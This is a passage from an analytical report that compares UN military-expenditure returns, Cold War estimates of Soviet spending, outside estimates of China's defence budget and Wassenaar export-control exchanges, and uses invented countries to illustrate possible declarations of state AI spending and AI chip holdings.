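States have moved towards shorter forms. Of the 81 returns in 2002, 70 used the standardised form, according to Kelly's *The reporting of military expenditure data to the United Nations*. Of the first 62 returns in 2025, 23 used the standardised form, 23 used the simplified form, 7 gave a single figure, 8 were nil returns and one used another format, according to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025).

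Even the long form may reveal little. Australia used it for 2024 but entered all 14 billion Australian dollars of its procurement under "other" and left the lines for aircraft, ships and missiles blank. Albania's published return has no figure for air force procurement and construction, but readers can work out by subtraction from the totals that it was about 3.2 billion leks, nearly a tenth of the country's military spending. This is a good reason to ask for totals as well as items.

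Nil returns need some care too. Kuwait and Liberia both filed one in 2025, and both have armed forces.

### Who reports, and how much of the world's spending?

The table combines counts by the UN and SIPRI. Those for 2015 and 2017 leave out late returns.

| Year | Returns | Year | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–90 (average) | 23 | 2014 | 49 |
| 1991–2000 (average) | 32 | 2015 | 43 |
| 2001 | 61 | 2016 | 49 |
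| 2002 | 81 | 2017 | 41 |
| 2009 | 58 | 2020 | 47 |
| 2010 | 60 | 2021 | 43 |
| 2011 | 67 | 2023 | 69 |
| 2012 | 49 | 2024 | 60 |
| 2013 | 56 | 2025 | 66 |

The share of UN members reporting their military spending peaked at 42 per cent in 2002 and was 34 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), which gives 58 returns for 2024 instead of 60.

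The simplified form was meant to attract more states, but it can't have caused the peak of 81 returns in 2002, because all of them were standardised forms or nil returns. The UN's regional workshops and appeals to governments are a more likely cause.

The returns filed in 2025 mostly cover spending in 2024. SIPRI puts world spending that year at $2,718 billion, of which the United States, China and Russia spent $1,460 billion, or 54 per cent. The first 62 returns included none from these three countries, so they covered at most 46 per cent of the total. The true share was probably well under 40 per cent, since India, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Poland were also missing. Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Italy and Israel reported. Four more returns arrived later. If one came from the United States, it would have added 37 percentage points to the share covered.

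This dependence on a few states is a serious weakness compared with the arms register, where an exporter's return can show what an importer left out. Nobody else reports a state's military spending to the UN, so a missing return leaves a gap in the UN's data.

Some large spenders have reported. Russia did so every year from 2001 to 2010, and the United States missed only one year. China reported three times in that decade, and India had not reported since the scheme began. The United States and Russia both reported again in 2015.

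### How good are the figures?

*Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020) found that only a few of the states taking part in such reporting schemes gave comprehensive and detailed information. *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022) reports that no state filled in the standardised form in full detail in 2020 or 2021.

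States also differ in what they include. The UN defines military expenditure as everything a state spends on "the uses and functions of its military forces", but few national budgets follow that definition. When SIPRI compared returns with other sources for the 2010 assessment, it found that states most often left out military pensions, followed by spending on administration and command and on paramilitary forces. Pensions made up 17 per cent of Austria's reported spending in 2024 and 39 per cent of Argentina's, so a state that left them out could appear to spend much less than a neighbour with the same army.

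Other spending is harder to find. A science ministry may pay for military research without labelling it as military, a special fund outside the budget may buy weapons, and some armed forces earn their own income from businesses. Many states also report planned rather than actual spending, because they have not closed their accounts by 30 April.

### Why don't states file figures they already publish?

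Secrecy explains a minority of the gaps in UN reporting. Of the 168 states whose military spending SIPRI estimated for 2021, 152 published their military budgets in official sources. Only 43 states filed a UN return that year, so more than 100 made their budgets public but did not report them to the UN.

The 2010 assessment looked more closely at 90 states that had reported on at most one of the years from 2002 to 2008. It searched online for what each of them published:

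| What the state published | States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 |
| A single total | 25 |
| A basic breakdown | 21 |
| Enough to complete the simplified form, or nearly so | 16 |
| No regular armed forces | 6 |
| No central government (Somalia) | 1 |

Secrecy could explain the failure to report by the 21 states that published nothing and perhaps by some of the 25 that published only a total, but not by the 16 that published detailed budgets or the six that only had to file a nil return.

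*Lack of staff* is a better explanation for some poorer states. To complete a report, an official may have to look for pensions in the social security budget and for border guards under the interior ministry. One defence budget that Wezeman and colleagues examined ran to 59 pages. But Kelly points out that many of the states that don't report have done so at least once, so they must be capable of it. By 2010, 124 states had reported at least once, but only 30 had reported every year since 2001.

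SIPRI tried to remove this obstacle in 2022 by preparing example returns for most UN members from their budget documents. Returns rose from 43 in 2021 to 69 in 2023. The timing suggests that the examples helped, though governments may have had other reasons to report after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In April 2026, UNODA and SIPRI were still training officials to reuse their published budgets, according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*.

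Lack of interest probably explains most of the remaining gaps. Government experts who reviewed the scheme in 2016–17 suggested that officials were tired of reporting, distrusted the data and saw little benefit in giving the UN figures that were available elsewhere, though they also mentioned lingering concerns about sensitivity. Sub-Saharan Africa fits the lack-of-interest explanation well. No state there had filed by September 2017, according to SIPRI (2017), but only five of the region's 47 countries in SIPRI's database lacked spending information for 2016. Many developing countries report more willingly to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank than to the UN, possibly because money may depend on it.

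Secrecy is an implausible reason for the United States not to report to the UN, since it already publishes its defence budget in far more detail than the UN requests. But SIPRI's conclusion that non-participation had nothing to do with sensitivity goes too far, because some states publish nothing, and those may be the ones their neighbours worry about most.

### A spending return for AI

An AI return should be much shorter than the standardised military form. The example below lists seven types of support and separates military spending from civil spending and from help to companies. Varland, the invented country from the earlier examples, has filled it in for 2026.

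| Millions of dollars | Civil bodies | Military | Support for companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 90 | 30 | – | 120 |
| Chips rented | 35 | 5 | – | 40 |
| Buildings | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Power | 8 | 3 | 25 | 36 |
| Research grants | 70 | 15 | 25 | 110 |
| Equity stakes | – | – | 200 | 200 |
| Tax relief | – | – | 300 | 300 |
| **Total** | **263** | **73** | **590** | **926** |

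Varland's government bought 4,000 chips at $30,000 each, a quarter of them for the military. The $35 million for rented chips paid for the national language model, which needed 12,000 chips for 48 days at $2.50 per chip-hour. The $25 million for companies under "power" is the value of a discount on their electricity.

The last two rows have no counterpart in the military form. *Equity stakes* are shares the state buys in AI companies and can sell later, unlike a grant. *Tax relief* is money the government never collected, so officials must estimate what companies would otherwise have paid. Together these rows make up more than half of Varland's total. If a neighbour with identical policies left out these rows, it would report $426 million, and readers might wrongly conclude that Varland did twice as much for AI.

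Several rules would prevent the most common gaps found in the military returns. Varland should count the money it paid during the year, regardless of what ministers had announced. It should include spending by cities and state-owned investment funds, and say whether it has left out any classified spending. Officials who can't complete the grid could give a single figure and list what it covers.

Most governments would find AI spending harder to report than military spending. A defence ministry has its own budget, whereas AI spending may be spread over the ministries of science, energy, industry and defence, which also buy computers for other purposes. A secretariat could help by sending each government a draft declaration based on its public budget, as SIPRI did for military spending.

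### Why spending is a weak measure of capability

The state pays for most of what an army has, so military spending gives some indication of the army's size. Most AI compute, however, belongs to a few large companies.

Suppose companies in Varland also bought 100,000 chips in 2026, at the same price of $30,000 each. They would have spent $3 billion on chips, 25 times as much as the government, but the return would include none of it. Suppose also that the government of Corvia, the other invented country, bought 60,000 chips for $1.8 billion and companies there bought none. Corvia would report about twice as much AI spending as Varland, even though it had added little more than half as many chips.

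Adding private investment to the form would reduce this problem, but large companies often publish one investment figure for their worldwide operations. A government would have to ask them what they spent on AI in its territory, and it might as well ask how many chips they installed there.

States that report the same spending can also end up with different amounts of compute, because chip prices and performance vary. With $300 million, a state that pays $30,000 per H100 gets 10,000 of them, while a state that has to buy through middlemen at $45,000 gets about 6,700. A third state might buy 20,000 domestic chips at $15,000 each, which would equal only 6,000 H100s if each had 30 per cent of an H100's speed.

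Military analysts have long faced a version of this difficulty, because one soldier's salary in one country may pay for several soldiers in another. In 1982 a group of UN experts recommended using exchange rates based on what each currency could buy for the armed forces, known as *purchasing power parities*. They also recognised that the figures might need verification.

Adjusting AI spending by a general purchasing power parity would overstate it in poorer countries, because buildings and wages are cheaper there but importers often pay the world price for chips. Suppose a state spends $300 million on imported chips and $100 million on buildings, and its building costs are half those in the United States. Doubling the whole budget to adjust for local prices would give $800 million, but only the building spending should be doubled, which gives $500 million. Readers can make this correction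 only if the return lists chips and buildings separately, as Varland's does.

Chips also improve, so a government with a constant budget may add more compute each year. Varland could solve most of these problems by writing "4,000 H100s" beside the $120 million. The spending figures would then be useful mainly for showing what a chip count leaves out, such as the military's 8 per cent share of the total and the $590 million in support for companies.

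## How far were Soviet and Chinese military budgets from outside estimates?

In 1980 the Soviet Union published a defence budget about a third as large as the lowest Western estimate. China's official budget is much closer to most outside estimates. SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is 37 per cent higher than the official figure, although a few American estimates have been about three times the official figure. Much of each gap comes from items the budgets leave out and from the prices analysts use, so a large gap is not in itself evidence of hidden weapons. A declaration of AI chips would avoid most arguments about prices, but not arguments about what the declaration covers.

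### A defence budget without weapons

For most of the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet government published its defence budget as a single line. In 1980 it was 17.1 billion rubles, less than 3 per cent of GDP. Russians spent more than that on sugar and sweets in government shops, according to an article from the Hoover Institution. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the 1988 figure was 20.2 billion, little changed in almost two decades. Yet US intelligence agencies believed that Soviet military spending had grown by nearly half between 1965 and 1975 alone.

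Western estimates of Soviet military spending were far higher than the declared budget, but they also differed from one another. For 1980, the lowest was SIPRI's, at 48.7 billion rubles, and the highest, from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), was more than twice that.

In January 1988 a Soviet official explained part of the gap by admitting that the published military budget did not include arms procurement. The figure may have been accurate for what it covered, but foreign governments could learn nothing from it about purchases of the tanks, ships and missiles that worried them most.

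### How the CIA made its own estimate

Since it could not rely on the published line, the CIA used what analysts call the building-block method. They first counted Soviet troops, weapons and bases with the help of satellite photographs and other intelligence. Then they put a price on each item and added up the results:

estimated spending = sum of (quantity × price)

Military research does not come in units that a satellite can photograph, so the analysts had to estimate it separately.

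The CIA estimated that Soviet procurement costs were growing by about 1 per cent a year in the early 1980s, while the DIA estimated 3 to 4 per cent. The DIA priced only 350 major weapon systems, whereas the CIA tried to cover all procurement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Both were US agencies, so outsiders could hardly treat either estimate as a neutral check on Moscow's figure.

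The CIA also calculated its totals in two currencies. The ruble estimate was meant to show what the forces cost the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put that cost at 40–45 billion rubles in 1970 and 52–57 billion in 1976, in constant prices. Those figures used the American definition of defence, and a broader Soviet definition would have added several billion rubles.

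The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* estimated what Soviet forces would have cost the United States. It put Soviet defence activities at about $120 billion in 1976, roughly a third more than American spending.

Dollar estimates were useful for comparing the size of the Soviet and American militaries, but they exaggerated what Moscow paid, especially for labour. In 1989 a Soviet conscript still earned only 7 rubles a month, about $12, so a million conscripts were paid 84 million rubles a year. The dollar estimates priced them at American military wages, so a pay rise for American soldiers could make Soviet spending look larger even if nothing had changed in the Soviet Union.

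### Why the estimate doubled in 1976

Suppose analysts count 1,000 new tanks a year and believe each costs 200,000 rubles, for a total of 200 million. If they learn that the price is actually 400,000 rubles, their spending estimate doubles to 400 million, but the number of tanks is still 1,000.

In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in rubles, mainly because it had underestimated Soviet weapon prices, not because it had discovered twice as many weapons. Its estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy rose from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. The revision meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought and that the same forces were a heavier burden on the economy.

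Critics doubted that prices explained the whole revision. CIA director William Colby had told a congressional subcommittee that weapons and construction fell from about 40 per cent of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20 per cent in 1972. After the revision, the CIA put the share at about 40 per cent throughout the 1970s. Because the CIA had also doubled its estimate of total spending, its estimate for weapons and construction had roughly quadrupled.

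The CIA probably knew the number of Soviet tanks much better than their cost. It could count tanks in satellite photographs, but it had to estimate their cost without market prices, because Soviet officials set prices themselves.

### Gorbachev's figure and the doubts about it

On 30 May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev told the new Soviet parliament that the military budget was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the previously published figure. Two Los Angeles Times articles converted this to dollars differently. *Gorbachev Cites Costs of Military* gave $123.6 billion, and *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* gave $119 billion. The American defence budget was about $305 billion.

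Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of staff who advised Gorbachev, said the new figure included everything military, and added, "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending." If that was true, earlier Soviet leaders could not have published an accurate total even if they had wanted to.

Few Western analysts accepted the new figure as complete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* compares four claims made in 1989 about the military's share of Soviet gross national product (GNP):

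| Who made the claim | Share of GNP |
|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defence minister, in March | 3% |
| Gorbachev, in May | 9% |
| CIA and DIA | 15–17% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, a private American group that favoured a stronger defence | 23–25% |

Scope explains some of this range. The committee said that other estimates left out expenses such as pensions and most military research.

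The agencies and Gorbachev also differed on the size of the Soviet economy. The CIA and DIA estimated Soviet military spending at 110–125 billion rubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. That is 42 to 62 per cent more than Gorbachev's figure, but their estimate of its share of GNP is 67 to 89 per cent higher than his. These figures imply a GNP of about 735 billion rubles for the agencies and 860 billion for Gorbachev. Using the agencies' GNP, Gorbachev's spending figure would be about 10.5 per cent of GNP instead of 9.

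Gorbachev had also promised to cut the budget by about 14 per cent. The two agencies complained that he had not said whether the cut applied to 1988 spending or to the plans for 1989 and 1990, or whether it allowed for inflation. A promise to limit growth in AI compute would also need a clear baseline.

Later evidence suggests that Western estimates in rubles were not too high. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) presents figures for 1976–80, from an apparently authoritative source, that are much larger than any independent estimate or official disclosure. Even if correct, these figures would not show that the Soviet Union had more weapons than outsiders had counted, because the extra rubles might reflect higher prices or broader coverage.

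### China's budget and its rivals

The Chinese government publishes a defence total each March. The 2026 total is 1.9096 trillion yuan, or $276.8 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). Exchange rates can give a misleading picture of the budget's growth. It rose by 7 per cent from 2025 in yuan but by 13 per cent in dollars, from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion, using the conversions in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS. Most of the difference is due to a stronger yuan.

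The outside estimates are for earlier years, so the table compares each with the official budget for the same year.

| Estimate | Year | Official budget (billion dollars) | Estimate (billion dollars) | Estimate as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2025 | 245 | 336 | 1.4 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies, London | 2024 | 231 | 325 | 1.4 |
| US Defense Department | 2024 | 231 | 305–377 | 1.3–1.6 |
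| Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank | 2025 | 245 | 330–450 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Highest American claims | 2023 | 220 | About 700 | About 3.2 |

The Defense Department's row applies the range in its 2025 report, 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget, to the 2024 budget. The gap it estimates has narrowed considerably since 2002, when it thought China might be spending four times the official figure or more. CSIS suggests that China's official figures may now be closer to actual spending than they used to be.

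The US Department of Defense estimated China's actual military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion, 40 to 90 per cent above the announced budget (Bertuca, 2024). The article gives a budget of $220 billion for 2023, but the estimate is 50 to 105 per cent above that figure. The reported percentages imply a budget of about $236 billion, so the estimate is probably for 2024 rather than 2023.

### What the Chinese budget leaves out

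SIPRI converts yuan at market exchange rates, so its estimate differs from China's official budget mainly because it counts spending that the budget leaves out. CSIS lists several omissions, including some military research, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds and the running costs of provincial bases. The budget also excludes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission. The force's central budget alone was 154.6 billion yuan ($21.5 billion) in 2024.

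China's military budget also includes some items that other countries fund outside theirs. The army covers disaster relief before civilian agencies reimburse it, and provides offices, assistants and special hospital access for retired senior officers. Other governments leave military spending out of their defense budgets too. India pays its paramilitary police through the home ministry, and the United States funds nuclear warheads through the Energy Department. The American items are easier to add back because the US government publishes them in detail.

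A government can also publish its total military budget but conceal what the money is for. SIPRI (2026) reports that a "classified residual" made up about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent in 2024.

### One budget, five exchange rates

Estimates that try to measure what the Chinese military can buy use purchasing power parities instead of the market exchange rate. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham 2024) shows how much the choice of rate changes the estimate. The table converts 100 billion yuan at the rates the paper discusses.

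| Rate | Yuan per dollar | 100 billion yuan in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate, 2017 | 6.8 | 14.7 billion |
| Parity for the whole economy, 2017 | 4.2 | 23.8 billion |
| Parity for machinery and equipment, 2017 | 9.3 | 10.8 billion |
| Military labour, as estimated by the economist Peter Robertson | 1.2 | 83.3 billion |
| Military labour, from sergeants' pay in 2024 | 2.7 | 37.0 billion |

The last rate comes from comparing sergeants' pay. A junior American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese sergeant of equivalent rank earns about 7,300 yuan, so a dollar of American pay corresponds to 2.7 yuan of Chinese pay. Robertson's rate makes Chinese military labour look more than twice as valuable.

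By the equipment rate, China pays more than the United States for comparable equipment, despite its reputation for cheap manufacturing. Fravel and colleagues explain that Chinese factories often rely on imported machine tools, chips and engines, and that developing substitutes at home is expensive.

### Splitting the gap for 2024

Fravel and colleagues start with the official 2024 budget of $232 billion. Adding the missing items raises it to $333 billion at market exchange rates. They then convert pay, operations and equipment at separate rates, which brings the total to $471 billion. Their figures make it possible to divide the $239 billion gap into scope, prices and possible concealment:

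| Part of the gap | Billion dollars | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 138 | Conversion by purchasing power instead of the market rate |
| Scope | 26 | Armed police and military construction, which China usually publishes in other accounts |
| Scope or concealment | 37 | Military pensions and family support, which China publishes only in part |
| Possible concealment | 38 | Extra military research and the coast guard, which the analysts had to estimate |

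Prices account for 58 per cent of the gap. At most $75 billion, or 31 per cent, could be concealment. The true amount may be much smaller, since a government might publish no figure for its coast guard simply because the money is spread over several agencies.

The split may miss secret programmes the analysts did not know about. They also left out nuclear weapons, intelligence and non-military space programmes for both countries, partly because much of that spending is classified.

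### The argument over $700 billion

In 2023 the American senator Dan Sullivan said that China was probably spending close to $700 billion on defence. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study put Chinese defence spending at 87 per cent of the American level.

Fravel and colleagues argue that such estimates often add items for China without adding them for the United States. The Heritage study, for instance, removed research from the American budget but added it to the Chinese one. Veterans' benefits make an even larger difference. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent $369 billion in 2024, more than China's entire official defence budget. When both totals include similar items, American spending is $1,229 billion to $1,319 billion and Chinese spending is $471 billion, or 36 to 38 per cent of the American total.

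Fravel and colleagues also object to the prices used in some high estimates, which convert the whole Chinese budget at the rate for the general economy, or use a low wage rate for soldiers and the general rate for everything else. Both methods inflate the cost of advanced weapons. They also doubt that cheap labour is much of a military advantage, since American troops are better trained and more experienced, and advanced ships and aircraft would matter more in a war between the United States and China.

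They also check the result against physical evidence. If China had been spending nearly $700 billion a year, they would expect it to have more modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. This reverses the building-block method by starting with a spending figure and checking whether China has the equipment to match it.

Supporters of higher estimates reply that Beijing's own figure is not credible. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* (2025) calls the official share of GDP, 1.5 per cent, implausibly low. However, its preferred range of $330–450 billion is well below $700 billion, and also below the $471 billion estimated by Fravel and colleagues. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, argues that the United States should train economists to estimate Chinese spending, as it once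 did for the Soviet Union. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute think tank defended her higher estimate in an interview with The Daily Wire, arguing that the United States does not outspend everyone once China's budget is measured "on a relative basis".

Both sides accept that the official budget is incomplete and that Chinese soldiers cost less than American ones, but they disagree about how much to add to the official figure. The conversion rate for equipment is probably the weakest part of the calculation by Fravel and colleagues, because it relies on a World Bank survey of machinery prices, which may be a poor guide to what a Chinese shipyard charges the navy. CSIS reports that equipment made up 36.6 per cent of China's military spending in 2022. If that share also applied in 2024, converting equipment at the general rate of 4.2 would add about $80 billion and bring the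 total to roughly $550 billion, still about $150 billion below the $700 billion estimate.

Fravel and colleagues warn that underestimating China's military spending could lead Washington to spend too little on deterrence, while overestimating it could lead Washington to overreact. They add that it would be foolish to encourage Chinese "hotheads" by telling them that China nearly matches American spending.

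### Chips have no exchange rate

A chip count avoids most of these disputes about prices. An H100 in Varland, the invented country from the earlier examples, does the same calculations as one in the United States, whatever its owner paid for it or pays the technicians. A chip declaration gives the quantities in the CIA's formula and leaves out the prices, which were less reliable.

Officials face a similar problem when they convert different chips into H100-equivalents, as the earlier comparison of H100s and H20s showed. They can avoid it by listing the chip models instead.

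The problem of scope remains. Suppose Varland declares 200,000 installed chips and outside researchers estimate 300,000. The gap might look like this:

| Part of the gap | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered but not yet installed | 20,000 |
| Rented by Varland's companies in other countries | 35,000 |
| Held by the intelligence services | 15,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** |

Varland's return mentions the first three items but gives a number only for the first. The unexplained chips might be in a secret data centre, or they might not exist. If the researchers' estimate could be wrong by 15 per cent, or 45,000 chips, the remaining 30,000 would not be evidence of concealment.

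To compare countries fairly, if the researchers add the chips that Varland's companies rent abroad, they should do the same for Corvia, the other invented country, and subtract those chips from the totals of the countries that house them. Varland could help by publishing a rough number for each exclusion, even "10,000 to 20,000" for the intelligence services. Otherwise readers might have a total without knowing what it covers, like those who studied the Soviet budget before 1988 and had no official word on whether it included weapons.

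## How do the Wassenaar states exchange information in confidence?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members tell one another in confidence what they sell to outsiders and which sales they refuse. A refusal notice can name the buyer, the middlemen and the stated use, which is far more than governments disclose in public returns such as those to the UN Register. Other members may still sell to that buyer, however, and in 2002 American auditors found that about half of the members sent their notices late. Russia, a member, has vetoed additions to the group's control lists, so the United States and the European Union control advanced AI chips under their own rules. A similar exchange on AI chips could help suppliers catch smugglers, but it would do little to reassure China, which is not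 a member.

### A club of suppliers

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Its members could veto one another's proposed exports, according to the Arms Control Association. The 17 members closed COCOM in March 1994 and invited former adversaries, including Russia, to help set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that 33 founding states agreed on its rules in July 1996.

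The new group gave up the veto over individual exports, so each member decides under its own laws whether to grant a licence. But the members decide by consensus on the rules, the control lists and the admission of new members, so any one of them can block a change. Applicants must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and have effective export controls.

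Members agree to control exports of everything on two lists, which means requiring a licence rather than banning the sale. The Munitions List covers military equipment. The Dual-Use List covers civilian goods, software and technology with military uses, with two annexes for the items that matter most, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over items on the Very Sensitive List but apply their own national criteria. For example, the United States stopped most exporters of these items from using several licensing exemptions, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

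### What members tell one another

The exchanges concern states outside the group. The table sets out the main ones, as the founding rules stood in July 2014.

| Exchange | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| General information on risks | No fixed date | Regions of concern, buyers' networks and routes, outsiders' weapons projects |
| Arms deliveries, in eight categories | Every six months | Quantity, recipient state and model, but no model for missiles |
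| Licences or transfers of sensitive and very sensitive goods | Twice a year, as totals | Item, number of units, destination country |
| Refusals for other dual-use goods | Twice a year, as totals | Item, destination, number of licences and units, reason |
| Refusals for sensitive and very sensitive goods | One by one, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Item, units, buyer, middlemen and their addresses, stated use, reason |
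| Approval of a sale that another member refused in the past three years (sensitive and very sensitive goods only) | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Notice of the approval |

The arms reports resemble those submitted to the UN Register, from which the group took its original categories, but they require more. Members report twice as often, include warships from 150 tonnes instead of 500, and have had a full category for small arms since 2003. On missiles, members disclose as little as UN members do.

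The general exchange has no counterpart in the UN scheme. In December 1996, for instance, members shared details of their export policies towards Sudan, central Africa and the former Yugoslavia. One suggested heading is "projects of concern", under which a member can describe a non-member's project, its level of technology, its future plans and the technology it still lacks. Such an entry resembles the project list in Varland's return, but other governments write it and the state concerned never sees it.

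Totals reveal much less than individual notices. If a member reports licences to export 24,000 units to one country over six months, its partners can't tell whether one company bought 20,000 of them or twenty companies bought 1,200 each.

### One refused export

Suppose the group had put AI chips on its Sensitive List, and Corvia and Varland, the two invented countries, were both members. A trading company in a country outside the group orders 2,000 chips from Corvia and names a local university as the user. The chips would need about 4 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Corvia's licensing officer finds that the university has no data centre of that size and refuses the licence on 2 March.

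Corvia should notify the other members by 1 April and must do so by 1 May. Its notice gives the number of chips, the trading company, the university, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. Officials in Varland add the notice to their files.

In June the same company orders 2,000 chips from a dealer in Varland. The licensing officer there finds Corvia's notice and can ask Corvia for more information through diplomatic channels. Varland may then refuse the licence too, or it may grant it. If it grants the licence on 10 June, it should tell all other members by 10 July and must tell them by 9 August. The chips could reach the buyer long before Corvia hears of the sale.

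The company could also have avoided the notice. If it had applied to Varland in mid-April, Corvia might not yet have sent anything. If it had ordered 1,200 chips through a new middleman, Varland might have decided that the sale was not "essentially identical" to the one Corvia refused, which is the test for reporting an approval. If AI chips were only on the ordinary Dual-Use List, Varland would have received a total for the country, without the name of the company or the university.

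The rules let Varland go ahead because each member has sole responsibility for its own licences. There are reasonable arguments for this. Varland may know something that Corvia doesn't, such as that the university has rented space in a suitable building. If one member's refusal bound the others, it would also bring back COCOM's veto in another form, and a state could use it to keep competitors out of a market it had already decided to leave. Russia and the Western members are unlikely to give each other that power.

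The duty to report the approval still has some value, because Varland's officials know they may have to explain their decision. In 2001 the United States proposed a stronger rule, a procedure for consulting on refusals, according to a document printed by the U.S. Congress. The 2014 rules don't include such a procedure.

A refusal notice also reveals to 41 other governments that somebody wants to buy 2,000 chips, which a rival supplier could use. The members therefore treat the exchanges as privileged diplomatic communications and promise to keep confidential both the information and any use they make of it.

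### How well do members comply?

Most of what outsiders know about compliance is old. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that about half of the Wassenaar members had not reported their export refusals on time. Only Wassenaar had reporting deadlines, so the auditors could not measure lateness in the other three groups.

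Between 1996 and 2001 the United States itself reported none of 27 licence refusals that it should have reported to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. GAO recommended that the State Department report a refusal as soon as it told the exporter that it intended to deny the licence. It also recommended a strategy for strengthening the groups. The State Department said the National Security Council was studying the matter, but GAO later learned the study was never completed.

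GAO also found that some members of the four groups took up to a year to write agreed list changes into national law. In the meantime, a buyer could look for the member with the weakest rules. GAO found that members also differed widely in how they controlled high-performance computers. The groups had no explicit way to enforce their commitments.

There is little evidence that the exchanges stop dangerous sales. GAO counted 951 refusal notices across the four groups, so members did use the system, but the count doesn't show how many buyers found another supplier. A former head of the Wassenaar secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", though he thought the situation would be worse without the group. Outsiders can't test his opinion because the notices are confidential.

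### Russia's veto

Consensus has become a more serious obstacle since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member. According to SIPRI, Russia has vetoed new entries on the control lists, and the group has failed to adopt several major proposals since that year.

Members still agree on smaller changes. At the latest plenary, in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, they updated the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new control on AI chips. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

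The effect on information sharing is harder to judge. According to the chair's statement, members continued to exchange information on transfers and risks, but the statement gives no figures and mentions Russia only in its list of members. Western governments have reason to be careful, because a report on a smuggling route into Russia would reach Russian officials too. The rules also do not require members to report sales they refuse to Russia, because the notices cover only non-members. The public record would not show whether members were filing every compulsory notice but keeping their more useful intelligence for smaller groups.

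There are doubts about the United States as well as Russia. SIPRI cites reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. States can still exchange confidential notices without meeting, but officials often learn what a notice means by asking follow-up questions.

### How AI chips came under control without consensus

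The United States has widened its controls on advanced chips for China since 2018, and under President Biden these often went beyond the lists agreed in multilateral groups. Other Wassenaar members followed with their own controls. SIPRI notes that they discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers within the Wassenaar Arrangement before adopting them nationally and in the EU, so the group was useful for discussion even when its members could not agree.

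The EU's common list could legally include only items that its member states had committed themselves to control under international arrangements. In January 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia was blocking new entries. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the Commission proposed that the member states accept matching commitments among themselves, after which it would add the items. The member states accepted such commitments in May 2025, and the EU created a separate "500 series" for the new entries. They accepted more commitments in April 2026, and the extended list took effect on 20 November.

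The EU now controls AI chips in two bands, using total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed and precision explained earlier:

- chips with a TPP of at least 6,000
- chips designed for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Using this measure makes it harder for designers to avoid the control by selling small, fast chips in larger numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, which is well inside the first band. An H20 has a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), so it would fall under the second band only if its circuits took up 400 square millimetres or less. Its processor is usually reported to be about twice that size, which leaves it outside both bands.

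Russia's veto did not keep the chips that matter most for AI off the EU's list, and the new entries automatically fall under the EU's ban on dual-use exports to Russia. But the veto did keep them off the group's own lists, and the duty to report refusals, which is the most detailed part of the exchange, applies only to items on those lists. If an EU country refuses to export a chip that only the 500 series covers, it has no duty under the Wassenaar rules to tell Japan or the United States. It may do so voluntarily, and governments that agreed on the controls probably have other channels.

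AI models fit the lists even less well. According to SIPRI, a model specially designed or modified for a controlled item, such as a weapon, may count as controlled software, but software in the public domain is generally exempt. Officials also struggle to detect transfers over the internet. States would therefore find it much easier to produce a denial notice for a shipment of chips than for a copy of a model.

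### A closed exchange on AI chips

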